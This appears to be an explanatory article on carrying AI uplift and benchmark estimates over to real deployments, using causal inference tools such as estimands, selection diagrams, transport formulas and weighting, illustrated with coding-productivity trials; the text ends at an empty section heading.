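# Transporting AI capability and uplift estimates from benchmarks to deployment

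## What a study measures and what a decision needs

Transporting an estimate means taking an effect measured in one setting and working out how large it would be in another. With artificial intelligence (AI), the first setting is usually a test, either a set of problems that a model answers or an experiment in which programmers may use an AI assistant on some jobs but not on others. The second is deployment, the use of an AI system outside tests, by whatever people and for whatever tasks. Forecasters, AI companies and regulators make decisions about deployment, often using numbers from tests. Social scientists have worried about the same problem since the 1950s and call it external validity. Their methods apply fairly well to AI, though they work less well in places, mainly because the thing under study keeps changing.

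### Two kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises with automatic checks. The score measures how well a model's answers match an answer key, which lets researchers compare models. No human user takes part. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report these scores as if they were capabilities. For example, they describe a model that does well on mathematics problems as having mathematical reasoning ability. The score does not show whether a person using the model will do better work.

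Uplift studies address that question directly. Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated alternative. Researchers usually measure it with a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI, or for which tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them. The studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. They point out that uplift can be zero or negative, despite its name. The stated alternative matters because a 20% uplift over a search engine is a different finding from a 20% uplift over last year's chatbot. Some control groups get an internet search engine, others get human experts or different software, and one interviewee observed that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot,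 GitHub's AI coding assistant.

In the first half of 2025, the research organisation METR ran an uplift study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

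Other experiments found the opposite. Peng and colleagues found that developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with Copilot. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which completed tasks rose by 26%. These results could all be correct, because they are averages over different people doing different things. Some notation makes this precise.

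### Potential outcomes

For a single task, Y(1) is the number of hours it would take with AI allowed, and Y(0) is the number it would take without. The effect of AI on that task is Y(1) − Y(0). If the task would take two hours without AI and two and a half with it, the effect is half an hour, a slowdown. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace this approach to Neyman's 1923 work on experiments and Rubin's 1974 extension of it. Nobody can observe both quantities, because the developer does the task only once, under one condition or the other. Researchers therefore can't measure the effect on a single task, so they try to estimate an average, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over some population.

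Randomization makes it possible to estimate that average. If a coin flip decides which tasks get AI, the two groups of tasks differ only by chance in difficulty, in who does them and in everything else, recorded or not. The difference between their mean times then estimates the average effect. This also requires two further assumptions, as Wang and colleagues explain. There must be only one version of the treatment, which fails if the developer updates the model halfway through the study. And the treatment of one unit must not affect the outcome of another, which fails if a programmer with AI fixes a bug that was holding up a colleague working without AI.

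The words "some population" are an important limitation. The developer trial randomized which tasks got AI, but not which developers took part, which projects they came from or which tasks they put forward. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, relate internal validity to effects within the study population, and hold that even in an experiment nothing guarantees that the results apply beyond it. People have to consent to take part, and those who consent may differ from those who refuse. Most such concerns arise because effects vary from unit to unit. If AI changed every task by the same amount, it wouldn't matter which tasks were sampled.

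Internal validity is the degree to which AI access, rather than something else, caused the difference the researchers observed. External validity is the degree to which that effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. Construct validity is the degree to which a score or outcome measure captures what it is meant to measure.

The usual worry about benchmarks is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. Trials have the same problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a trial that claims to measure writing quality but only counts words, which would produce "a credible answer to the wrong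 question" even if participants were properly randomized.

### Six ways in which the target can differ

The target population is the people, tasks and settings that a decision is about. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, sort the possible differences between a study and its target into units, treatments, outcomes, settings and time, and add the mechanism that produces the effect. For AI, it helps to split the units into people and tasks.

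People differ in how much they gain. In the field experiments with 4,867 developers, the less experienced gained more, so an average from a junior team would overstate the gain for a senior one. Gains vary at least as much between tasks. Becker and colleagues object that the web-server exercise is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the models' training data, so a speedup there is weak evidence of a speedup in fixing a bug in a million-line program.

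The setting is everything around the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI tool for diagnosis may help only where a specialist oversees its use. A clinic without specialists would then see little of the benefit. The AI system's version can also change without notice. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update, and that the earlier snapshot was no longer available.

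A study may also measure a different outcome from the one that matters for the decision. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports on usage data from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 their individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than the gains. Managers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, depending on whether they count finished tasks or working software.

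Uplift estimates also depend on the date of the study. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 and estimated that, for the ten developers who returned from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers would not work without AI, but the change from the first study is still large. The date matters beyond the model version because people also learn. One practitioner in the interviews expected a complete novice to show little uplift at first, and perhaps a good deal after six months with such tools.

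These differences can interact. As Findley and colleagues point out, a result may hold at a later date, or with a new outcome measure, and still fail when both change at once. On their account, the mechanism behind the result must also operate in the new setting. If AI speeds up junior programmers by supplying knowledge they lack, the gain should shrink as they learn the codebase, but there is no reason to expect this if it helps by saving them typing. Anyone applying the result to a senior team therefore has to judge which mechanism is at work. Selection diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark where two populations may differ, can express that judgment formally.

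The eight threats to external validity in the *Principles and Guidelines* fall mostly under the same headings. Three concern people: samples of Western students, participants chosen because they were easy to reach, and benefits that go to novices but not experts. Two others are artificial tasks and a test environment without distractions or time pressure. Two concern the AI, which may be configured differently from the one in ordinary use or belong to an older generation. The last is duration, since an hour-long experiment cannot show whether workers build skill or come to depend on the tool. The framework covers the outcome measure under construct validity instead, so a reader who checks only the external-validity list would miss the gap between finished tasks and working software, which may be one of the larger gaps.

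The framework's advice is to read a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration", not about AI in general. It also supplies a model sentence with blanks for population, AI access, effect, comparison and period. For the developer trial, the completed sentence would read roughly: On 246 tasks from mature open-source projects, permission to use AI tools raised the completion times of 16 experienced developers by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%), compared with no generative AI, between February and June 2025. Broader claims need more evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow these guidelines turn out better, but filling in the sentence takes little effort. Becker and colleagues limited their claims in a similar way, writing that their result does not imply that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models will fail to speed up developers in this one.

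### Generalizing and transporting

Imagine a company with 400 engineers. If it draws 40 of them by lot and runs a trial, it can generalize the result to all 400, because the sample is part of the population. If it reads about the developer trial and applies the 19% to its own staff, it is transporting, because none of those 16 people work there. Findley and colleagues consider transporting the harder of the two in general, and they give a formula that covers both:

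study estimate = effect in the target + internal biases + sample bias + variable bias

Randomization deals with the internal biases. Variable bias is the gap between the effect on what the researchers measured and the effect on what the decision-maker cares about. Sample bias is the share of the target population that the sample leaves out, multiplied by the difference between the average effects inside and outside the sample.

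Suppose the company picks its 40 most senior engineers for the trial instead of using a lottery. AI saves each of them one hour a week and would save each of the other 360 five hours. The average saving across all 400 is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 hours, but even a well-run trial would estimate one hour. The sample bias is 0.9 × (1 − 5) = −3.6 hours, and randomly assigning AI access among the 40 doesn't reduce it.

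Researchers disagree about how much this should lower confidence in randomized trials. Findley and colleagues see no reason in advance to prefer a trial on an unrepresentative sample to an observational comparison on a representative one, since either bias could be larger. Athey and Imbens give experiments a special role and argue that observational studies of the same population generalize no better. Observational comparisons of AI use have a particular problem because early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated. A company that compares them with employees who haven't adopted AI replaces the bias from an unrepresentative sample with bias from who chooses to adopt.

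Even the lottery does not remove the need for transport entirely, because the company ran its trial this year but is deciding about next year, when it will use next year's models.

### From a question to an estimand

If management asks whether to expect its engineers to be faster with AI, nobody can answer without knowing what AI is being compared with, which work is involved, and whose hours are counted. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) insist that every quantitative study must be able to state its estimand, the exact quantity it tries to estimate, in terms that exist outside any statistical model.

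Drug regulators routinely ask for this. Under the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US version of an international guideline, a drug company specifies the treatment and its alternative, the population, the variable to record for each patient, a summary across patients, and how it will handle intercurrent events. These are events after treatment starts, such as a patient switching drugs, that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Drury et al. (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, list the same five components and treat the framework as complementary to potential outcomes.

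For the engineers, "with AI" might mean having a licence for a particular coding agent. The alternative is whatever they do now, which for many already includes using a chatbot. The company is buying access, so it wants the average effect of access across all the engineers, including those who won't use the tool. The effect on those who do use it is a different estimand. The population is all 400 engineers and the tasks they will be given over the next six months. The variable is the hours of work needed to get a change accepted, including review.

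Analysts also have to decide how to handle intercurrent events, such as unfinished tasks. In METR's second study, some developers were less likely to finish a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI. Dropping unfinished tasks from the analysis estimates a different quantity than counting the hours spent on them.

The way a study summarizes changes in working time can reverse its conclusion. Suppose AI cuts one ten-hour job to five hours and stretches each of nine one-hour jobs to 1.2 hours. Total time, which is the figure a company that pays for hours needs, falls 17%, from 19 hours to 15.8. But if the percentage changes are averaged across the ten jobs, work takes 13% longer.

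The question has now become an estimand: the percentage change in total working hours, over all jobs in the next six months, if all 400 engineers had the licence compared with none of them having it. Next to the developer trial it looks like this:

| | Becker and colleagues | The company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16 experienced open-source developers | 400 engineers, junior and senior |
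| Tasks | 246 tasks, two hours on average | Every job of the next six months |
| Setting | Mature public projects that the developers knew well | The company's own code, deadlines and review rules |
| AI system | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The coding agent on offer, updates included |
| Comparison | No generative AI | Current tools, chatbots included |
| Outcome | Self-reported hours, review included | Hours up to an accepted change |
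| Date | February to June 2025 | The next six months |

Only the outcome row comes close to matching. The 19% estimates the trial's own estimand and, taken alone, is a poor guide for this company. The FDA guidance recommends defining the question first and then choosing the data and analysis to answer it, and it warns against choosing a question to fit a trial that already exists.

A regulator worried about misuse needs yet another estimand. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate how well users perform with AI today with how well they would perform a few years after a model's launch, once practice had made them much better at using it. Safety decisions often depend on the later performance. Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they study students or professionals instead, whose motives and constraints are different.

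## When an effect can be carried from one population to another

The developer trial and the company with 400 engineers differ in almost every respect, but not every difference changes AI's effect on working time. The company can ignore some differences and correct for others using its own records. For the rest, it can't use the trial's result without running an experiment itself. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) give a theory for telling these differences apart in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*. They complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats to external validity, because anyone who spells out the assumptions under which a result does carry over invites criticism. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They aim to state the assumptions and work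 out which ones are enough for a result to carry over.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it, plus unrecorded background influences. Where an unrecorded influence affects two variables, researchers draw a dashed, two-headed arc between them. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect instead of just allowing for one.

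Suppose programmers at a company can choose whether to use AI. X is whether the programmer uses AI on a task, Y is the number of hours the task takes, and Z is how well the programmer knows the codebase. Z has an arrow into Y, because people who know the code finish sooner. Z also has an arrow into X if newcomers use AI more often. Anyone who compares tasks done with AI to tasks done without it is then partly comparing newcomers with veterans.

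Pearl's notation distinguishes what people observe from what would happen if someone intervened. P(y | x) is the distribution of hours on tasks where the programmer happened to use AI. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution that would result if someone imposed AI on every task, or removed it from every task. The operator do(x) replaces the function that determines X with a fixed value and leaves every other function unchanged. On the graph, this deletes all arrows into X. Assigning AI by coin flip deletes the same arrows, so a randomized trial estimates P(y | do(x)) even if nobody knows what else affects the hours. In terms of potential outcomes, do(AI) gives the distribution of Y(1), and do(no AI) gives that of Y(0).

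A graph also implies that some variables are statistically independent of others. In a chain, A → B → C, A helps to predict C, but stops helping once B is known. The same is true of a common cause, A ← B → C. With a common effect, A → B ← C, A and C are unrelated until B is known. For instance, bugs and slow reviews may be unrelated, but both delay releases. Among delayed releases, those without a serious bug are therefore more likely to have had a slow review. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked in one of these ways, and then neither helps to predict the other.

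### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a single causal graph for two populations. The study and target share the same variables and arrows, and the analyst adds a node S with an arrow into every variable whose function or background influences might differ between them. An asterisk marks the target, so P(z) is the distribution of familiarity in the study and P∗(z) is the distribution at the company. If a variable has no arrow from S, the analyst assumes it is generated the same way in both populations. For example, an S arrow into familiarity but not into hours means that the two workforces may know their code to different degrees, but a newcomer with AI would take the same average time in both. If S points at every variable, the populations share no known mechanism, and the trial doesn't help estimate the effect at the company.

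Researchers have experimental and observational data from the study population, but only observational data from the target population. The effect in the target population, P∗(y | do(x)), is defined as transportable if the data from both populations determine a single value for it in every model that fits the diagram.

To find out whether they do, Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. One rule lets the analyst drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, another lets them replace an action with an observation where hidden causes don't make the two give different results, and the last lets them drop an action that has no effect. Each applies only if certain variables are d-separated in the graph. The analyst writes the target effect as P(y | do(x), s∗), where s∗ stands for being in the target, and rewrites it until no term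 contains both do and S. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes the aim as separating the two. The analyst can estimate the terms without S from the trial and those without do by observing the target.

An easy case is when the S arrow points only at X. For example, engineers at the target company might use AI twice as often as those in the study population. That difference alone doesn't change AI's effect on a task, and the coin flip already removed the usual influences on AI use in the study. The company can therefore use the trial's result unchanged.

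### When the workforce differs: newcomers and veterans

Now let S point at familiarity, which was there before anyone used AI and affects the hours. The derivation takes two steps:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P∗(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z | do(x))

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z)

The first line splits the target effect by level of familiarity, which is always valid. In the second line, the asterisk disappears from the first term because familiarity and AI use together d-separate hours from S once the arrows into X are removed. Pearl and Bareinboim call a variable or set of variables with this property S-admissible. The do(x) disappears from the last term because AI can't change how well someone knew the code beforehand. The result is a transport formula, which takes the effect within each familiarity group from the trial and the sizes of the groups from the target.

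A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of workers can matter. AI cuts task time by 30% for newcomers to a codebase and adds 10% for veterans. In the study, newcomers do 20% of the work, so the average effect is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2%, a slight slowdown. At the target company, newcomers do 70% of the work, so the average is 0.7 × (−30) + 0.3 × 10 = −18%, a large speedup. Because the tool has the same effect on each group in both places, the company can calculate its average from the share of work each group does, without running a trial.

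The formula has to be applied to hours. It gives the average hours per task with AI and without it, and the percentage saving is then calculated from those two averages. Suppose that the 20% and 70% are newcomers' shares of tasks in the study and at the company, and that without AI a task takes a newcomer three hours and a veteran an hour and a half. With AI, the study average then falls from 1.8 hours to 1.74, a 3% saving, and the company average falls from 2.55 hours to about 1.97, a 23% saving. Averaging the percentages over tasks would have made the study's saving look like a slowdown. With many variables instead of one, analysts need weighting or modelling to do the same arithmetic, which the next section covers.

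### When only a proxy differs: job titles

Familiarity is awkward to measure, and many companies would use job titles instead. Pearl and Bareinboim's own example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply in New York. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but nobody recorded it. Researchers recorded language skill, which goes along with age and has no effect on the outcome. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers merely pick up language skills earlier, the right transport formula is

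P∗(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

and correcting for language skill makes the estimate worse. The graph shows why. Language skill is a common effect of age and of whatever differs between the cities. Left alone, it closes the path from S to the outcome. An analyst who adjusts for it opens that path, because a New Yorker with a given skill level is probably younger than a person in Los Angeles with the same skill.

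Suppose 80% of the staff in the study are veterans, and three quarters of the veterans but none of the newcomers are senior engineers. Seniors then make up 60% of the staff, and the juniors are half newcomers and half veterans. The trial finds that AI slows seniors by 10% and speeds juniors up by 10%, but nobody records familiarity. At the target company, only 22.5% of the staff are seniors. Reweighting by title gives 0.225 × 10 + 0.775 × (−10) = −5.5%, which is a 5.5% speedup.

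The company may have just as many veterans as the study but promote people less readily. S then points at the title, and the true effect is still +2%. Or it may promote by the same rules and really have 70% newcomers. S then points at familiarity, which nobody measured, and the true effect is −18%. The title counts are identical in both cases, and the reweighted figure is wrong in both. Telling the cases apart requires finding out how the company promotes people or, better, measuring familiarity.

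### When people use the tool differently: a mediator

A mediator is a variable through which the treatment acts on the outcome. In medicine, cholesterol might mediate a drug's effect on heart disease. For a coding agent, the mediator could be whether the programmer delegates the whole change to the agent or only asks it questions. AI access affects delegation, and both affect the hours. If the target company has trained its engineers to delegate more, S points at delegation.

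The formula for newcomers and veterans no longer works, because delegation depends on the treatment. The first step of the derivation still holds, but P∗(z | do(x)) does not reduce to P∗(z). If nothing hidden affects both AI use and delegation at the company, it equals P∗(z | x), the share of delegated tasks among those where engineers already use AI. The result is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) · P∗(z | x)

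In another example with invented numbers, a task takes 2 hours without AI, 1.4 hours if a programmer with AI delegates it, and 2.2 hours if they have AI but don't delegate. In the study, programmers with AI delegate 40% of tasks, so the average is 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.88 hours, a saving of 6%. At the company, programmers with AI delegate 80%, which gives 1.56 hours and a saving of 22%. If the company so far uses AI on only half its tasks, delegated tasks are 40% of all its tasks. An analyst who used that 40% as the weight would get a saving of 6% instead of 22%.

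Two assumptions here are easy to miss. The first is that no hidden cause affects both delegation and hours. Randomization doesn't guarantee this, because it determines only who has AI, and programmers still choose what to delegate. If programmers in the study delegated the easy jobs, the 1.4 hours partly reflects how easy those jobs were, and a company that delegates 80% of its work must be delegating harder ones. The second assumption is that the engineers who already use AI at the company delegate as much as the rest would if they had it. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if this is doubtful, a second experiment in the target population can measure the effect on the mediator alone. The company could give AI to a random group of engineers and count how often they delegate, without timing their work.

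### When no formula exists

Finally, the company may differ from the study in something unrecorded that affects the hours, perhaps its approval process or the state of its code. S then points directly to Y. If the company's engineers use AI for reasons unrelated to how long a task will take, the company can still estimate the effect without the trial by comparing its own tasks with and without AI.

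If a hidden cause also affects both AI use and hours, the effect can't be carried over to the target population. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this by constructing two models that match on everything the researchers could observe but give different effects in the target population. Their models use abstract binary variables, but they translate well enough to programmers.

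In the firm that ran the trial, half of all tasks look suited to AI. A task runs late if the programmer uses AI on one that doesn't look suited, or works by hand on one that does. When programmers choose for themselves, they always choose correctly and nothing runs late. In the trial, a coin flip decides whether they use AI, and half the tasks run late with AI and half without it. At the target firm, every task runs late. One explanation is that appearances mislead there, so programmers who go by them always choose wrongly. Another is that a slow approval step delays everything. Both explanations fit the trial and both firms' ordinary records. But if the target firm required AI on every task, half its tasks would run late under the first explanation and all of them under the second. A bigger trial at the first firm, or another year of records from the target firm, would not show which explanation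 is right.

### What completeness guarantees

Bareinboim and Pearl's main result is an algorithm that returns a correct transport formula whenever one exists, so if it fails, the analyst knows there is no formula to find. The algorithm takes a selection diagram, breaks the problem into pieces, and tries to get each piece either from the trial or from observing the target. When it fails, it returns the part of the diagram that prevents transport, which is roughly a cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes, with the treatment inside it and an S arrow pointing in. This pattern can prevent transport even when it occurs around an earlier variable on the way to the outcome. An analyst can run the algorithm before collecting any data to learn which variables to measure.

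The guarantee holds only if the diagram is right, which the algorithm cannot check. The algorithm also doesn't account for small samples or badly measured variables. It assumes nothing about the shape of the functions relating the variables, so any variable with an arrow into the outcome could change the size of the effect in any way. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis. An analyst who assumes more, for instance that two influences add up, can sometimes get an answer where the algorithm finds none.

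*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows what such assumptions can do when whole sites differ. It uses trials of microcredit in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh, Bosnia and Herzegovina, where interest rates and loan sizes are different. Six sites allow at most five independent comparisons, and the model has nine terms for site characteristics, so many different predictions fit the data equally well. Recruiting more households in the same six countries would make each country's estimate more precise but would not add a comparison between countries. The paper therefore calculates the highest and lowest effects compatible with the data and a stated restriction.

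In an invented example modeled on one from Boyarsky and colleagues, one trial takes place at a firm with a small codebase and light review, where AI changes task time by −30%. Another takes place at a firm with a large codebase and strict review, where the change is +10%. The target firm has a large codebase and light review. If the effects of the two features add up, together they account for the 40-point difference, but the analyst can't tell from the trials how much each contributes. If the analyst assumes that neither feature can shift the effect by more than 30 points, codebase size must account for between 10 and 30 points, and the effect at the target lies between −20% and 0%. Under that assumption AI doesn't slow the target down, though it may not help either. If the analyst assumes only that neither feature makes AI more useful, the range widens to between −30% and +10%. Boyarsky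 and colleagues' method can also include interactions between site features, and an analyst can limit how large these are relative to the direct effects. The method assumes, without testing it, that site features shift the effect by the same amount for everyone, so that strict review would change AI's effect equally for newcomers and veterans.

### A diagram for a trial of AI coding tools

For the 2025 developer trial, a reasonable causal graph would have these arrows:

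- permission to use AI → hours
- permission to use AI → time spent checking and repairing AI output → hours
- familiarity with the task and the code → hours
- size and age of the codebase → hours
- size and age of the codebase → time spent checking and repairing AI output

No arrow points at permission, because a coin flip decided it. To carry the result to the company with 400 engineers, we would have to draw arrows from S to familiarity and the codebase, and probably to checking and repairing, since the company would use a newer AI system. It is harder to decide whether S also needs an arrow to hours.

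The familiarity arrow is the easiest to defend. Becker and colleagues asked developers to rate their experience with each kind of task before random assignment, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking things up. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. The ratings cover only the second half of the study, and the authors call the evidence moderate and warn that the trial is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

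General experience is different from familiarity with a codebase, and the evidence on its effect conflicts. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an experiment at a bank in which programmers with an AI assistant finished 42% faster, and those less proficient in the programming language gained most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites research in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers. Someone with twenty years in the profession can be new to a codebase, so a company that reweights by years of experience may be repeating the mistake with the job titles.

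The codebase arrow is plausible, but the trial can't measure it well. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated projects. But the trial's projects averaged over a million lines of code and ten years of age, so it provides little evidence about the effect on small, new ones. The formula requires an effect estimate for every kind of codebase in the target, and reweighting can't replace a missing estimate. METR's second study recruited 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Their tasks took an estimated 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more), while those of the returning developers took 18% less. If AI were useful mainly because codebases were small, we would expect the new recruits to have gained more than the returning developers. But the intervals overlap, the two groups differ in other ways, and METR distrusts the data.

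Some arrows can be left out with a little supporting evidence. In the first trial, inexperience with Cursor, the AI code editor most of the developers worked with, does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These results are little evidence about developers with a thousand hours of practice.

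Checking and repairing looks like a good mediator. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and over half said they often had to make major changes to its code. The company could apply the mediator formula if a newer system changed only how much of its output needs repair, but newer systems also change how people work. In METR's second study, some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was busy, and some took on different kinds of tasks. Review rules and quality standards probably also differ in ways nobody has recorded. The diagram for a trial from early 2025 and a tool from late 2026 therefore needs an S arrow into hours. It also needs the hidden common cause, because engineers pick AI for the tasks where they expect it to help. No formula exists for that diagram. A trial that uses the company's current tool at a similar firm is much more promising,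 because the main difference may be who works there.

Averaging the trials' conflicting results would not solve this problem, because the average would describe no particular population. Pearl compares the usual practice of averaging studies to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes instead splitting the target effect into parts and taking each part from a study where the relevant mechanism is the same as in the target population. The effect on newcomers could come from one trial and the effect on veterans from another, provided that both used a comparable AI system.

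### When nobody knows the diagram

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025) object in *Transportability without Graphs* that the real diagram is rarely known, and offer a method that doesn't need one. They look for a set of background variables such that, among people with the same values of those variables, outcomes in the trial match the outcomes of people in the target population who choose the treatment for themselves. If the outcomes match, then unless two biases happen to cancel exactly, those variables account for both the difference between the populations and the hidden reasons for choosing the treatment. The method did well on simulated and partly simulated data.

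The method also requires the company to have records of tasks done with and without AI, including the same background variables that the trial recorded. If keen engineers adopted AI first and nobody measured keenness, the two sets of outcomes won't match and the method gives no answer, even where the simple formula for newcomers and veterans would have been correct. So the method can sometimes confirm that an effect carries over, but when it gives no answer, the effect may still carry over.

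Pearl and Bareinboim reply that any attempt to learn about causes from observation requires similar judgements about what has been left out. Drawing the diagram at least shows what an analyst needs to know and how far the conclusion depends on what nobody knows. This seems right to me, but it is a modest defence.

 It is worth most when the analyst puts numbers on it.

The −18% forecast for the company with 70% newcomers depends on the assumption that newcomers there gain as much from AI as newcomers in the study. If they gained 15% instead of 30%, the company's average would be −7.5%, and the saving would vanish only if their gain fell to about 4%. The figure for veterans matters much less, since AI would have to slow them by 70% to cancel the saving. An unrecorded difference, such as stricter review of AI-written code, would have to add 18 points to everybody's task time to do the same.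 A manager who doubts the forecast can therefore start by checking the newcomers' gain, and a short trial with newcomers alone would be enough.

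## Estimating the effect in the target population

When the only characteristic that matters is whether a programmer is a newcomer or a veteran, the transport formula takes two lines of arithmetic. Real trials record many characteristics, some of them continuous, and often no participant matches a given engineer in the target population on all of them. Analysts then need a statistical model to make up for the missing matches. Degtiar and Rose (2023), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, describe methods that weight the study's participants, methods that predict outcomes for people in the target population, and methods that do both.

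### Weighting the participants

Weighting counts some participants more than others so that the sample resembles the target population. Suppose a trial has 100 programmers, of whom 20 are newcomers to their codebase and 80 are veterans. At the target company, 280 of the 400 engineers (70%) are newcomers, and everybody does the same number of tasks. Each newcomer in the trial gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each veteran gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The newcomers' weights then total 70 and the veterans' total 30, which matches the company's 70/30 split.

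To find weights for many characteristics at once, the analyst pools the participants with people from the target and fits a model, often a logistic regression, of who is in the study. The model gives each person a probability π of being in it, given their characteristics X. The weight is the odds of being outside the study:

w = (1 − π(X)) / π(X)

For newcomers the odds are 280/20 = 14, and for veterans 120/80 = 1.5. Both are four times the earlier weights, because the company is four times as large as the trial, and the factor of four cancels in the next step. If the participants come from within the target population, the weight is 1/π instead, which is why statisticians call the method inverse probability of sampling weighting. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the outcomes Y in each arm of the trial:

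average under a = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over participants assigned to a

Here a indicates whether AI is used. With the task times from the earlier example, the weighted averages are 2.55 hours without AI and about 1.97 hours with it, the same values the transport formula gives.

The estimate is less precise than the number of participants suggests, because it leans heavily on 20 people. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

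(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 256.25 ≈ 39

The weighted trial has an effective sample size of about 39, meaning it is about as informative as a trial with 39 participants who matched the company's mix from the start. Its confidence interval is about 1.6 times as wide as that of a trial with 100 such participants. If the trial had included only 5 newcomers, each would have a weight of 14 and the effective sample size would be about 10. Recruiting 20 more newcomers for the original trial would raise its effective sample size from 39 to 75, while recruiting 20 more veterans would raise it by less than one.

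Analysts sometimes trim large weights to get a narrower interval. Degtiar and Rose warn that trimming introduces bias, because it changes the population the estimate describes. If the analyst caps each newcomer's weight at 2, the newcomers' weights total 40 and the veterans' total 30, so the result applies to a company with 57% newcomers.

### Predicting outcomes for the target's own people

Outcome regression leaves the participants' weights alone. The analyst fits one model of task time to the participants who had AI and another to those who didn't. Both models then predict a time for every engineer at the company, and the analyst averages the differences:

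effect = (1/m) Σⱼ [μ̂₁(Xⱼ) − μ̂₀(Xⱼ)]

Here m is the number of engineers in the target population, Xⱼ describes engineer j, and μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the predictions with and without AI. Statisticians call this the g-formula. It requires data on the engineers' characteristics but not their task times.

With only two groups, the best prediction for a newcomer is the newcomers' average, so the g-formula gives the same estimate as weighting, with the same precision. Regression is more precise only if the analyst assumes a shape for the relationship between experience and task time. For example, if task time changes linearly with years on the codebase, data from participants with three years' experience help predict the time of someone with one.

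The same assumption can also produce an estimate where there is no evidence. Suppose everyone in a trial has worked on their codebase for at least two years, and AI saves 20 minutes per task for people with two years' experience and nothing for people with six. A straight line predicts a saving of 30 minutes for someone who started today. But someone new to the codebase may miss the AI's mistakes and lose time. Degtiar and Rose note that analysts who extrapolate like this often report intervals that don't reflect the extra uncertainty. Weighting at least gives a warning, because the weights become huge when the trial has few people like those in the target population.

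### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimator starts from the regression's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors that the regression made in the trial. For each condition a:

average under a = (1/m) Σⱼ μ̂ₐ(Xⱼ) + Σ wᵢ[Yᵢ − μ̂ₐ(Xᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ

The correction works even if the regression ignores familiarity and predicts the trial's overall average for everyone, which is 1.8 hours without AI. Newcomers took 1.2 hours longer than this and veterans 0.3 hours less, so the average error, weighted by the company's proportions, is 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.75 hours. Adding it to 1.8 gives 2.55, the right answer. The same calculation with AI gives 1.97. If instead the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each group, so in a large trial the wrong weights don't distort the estimate.

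A doubly robust estimator is reliable in large samples if either of its two models is correct. It does not protect against a missing effect modifier, because neither model can adjust for a characteristic that nobody recorded.

### What the methods assume

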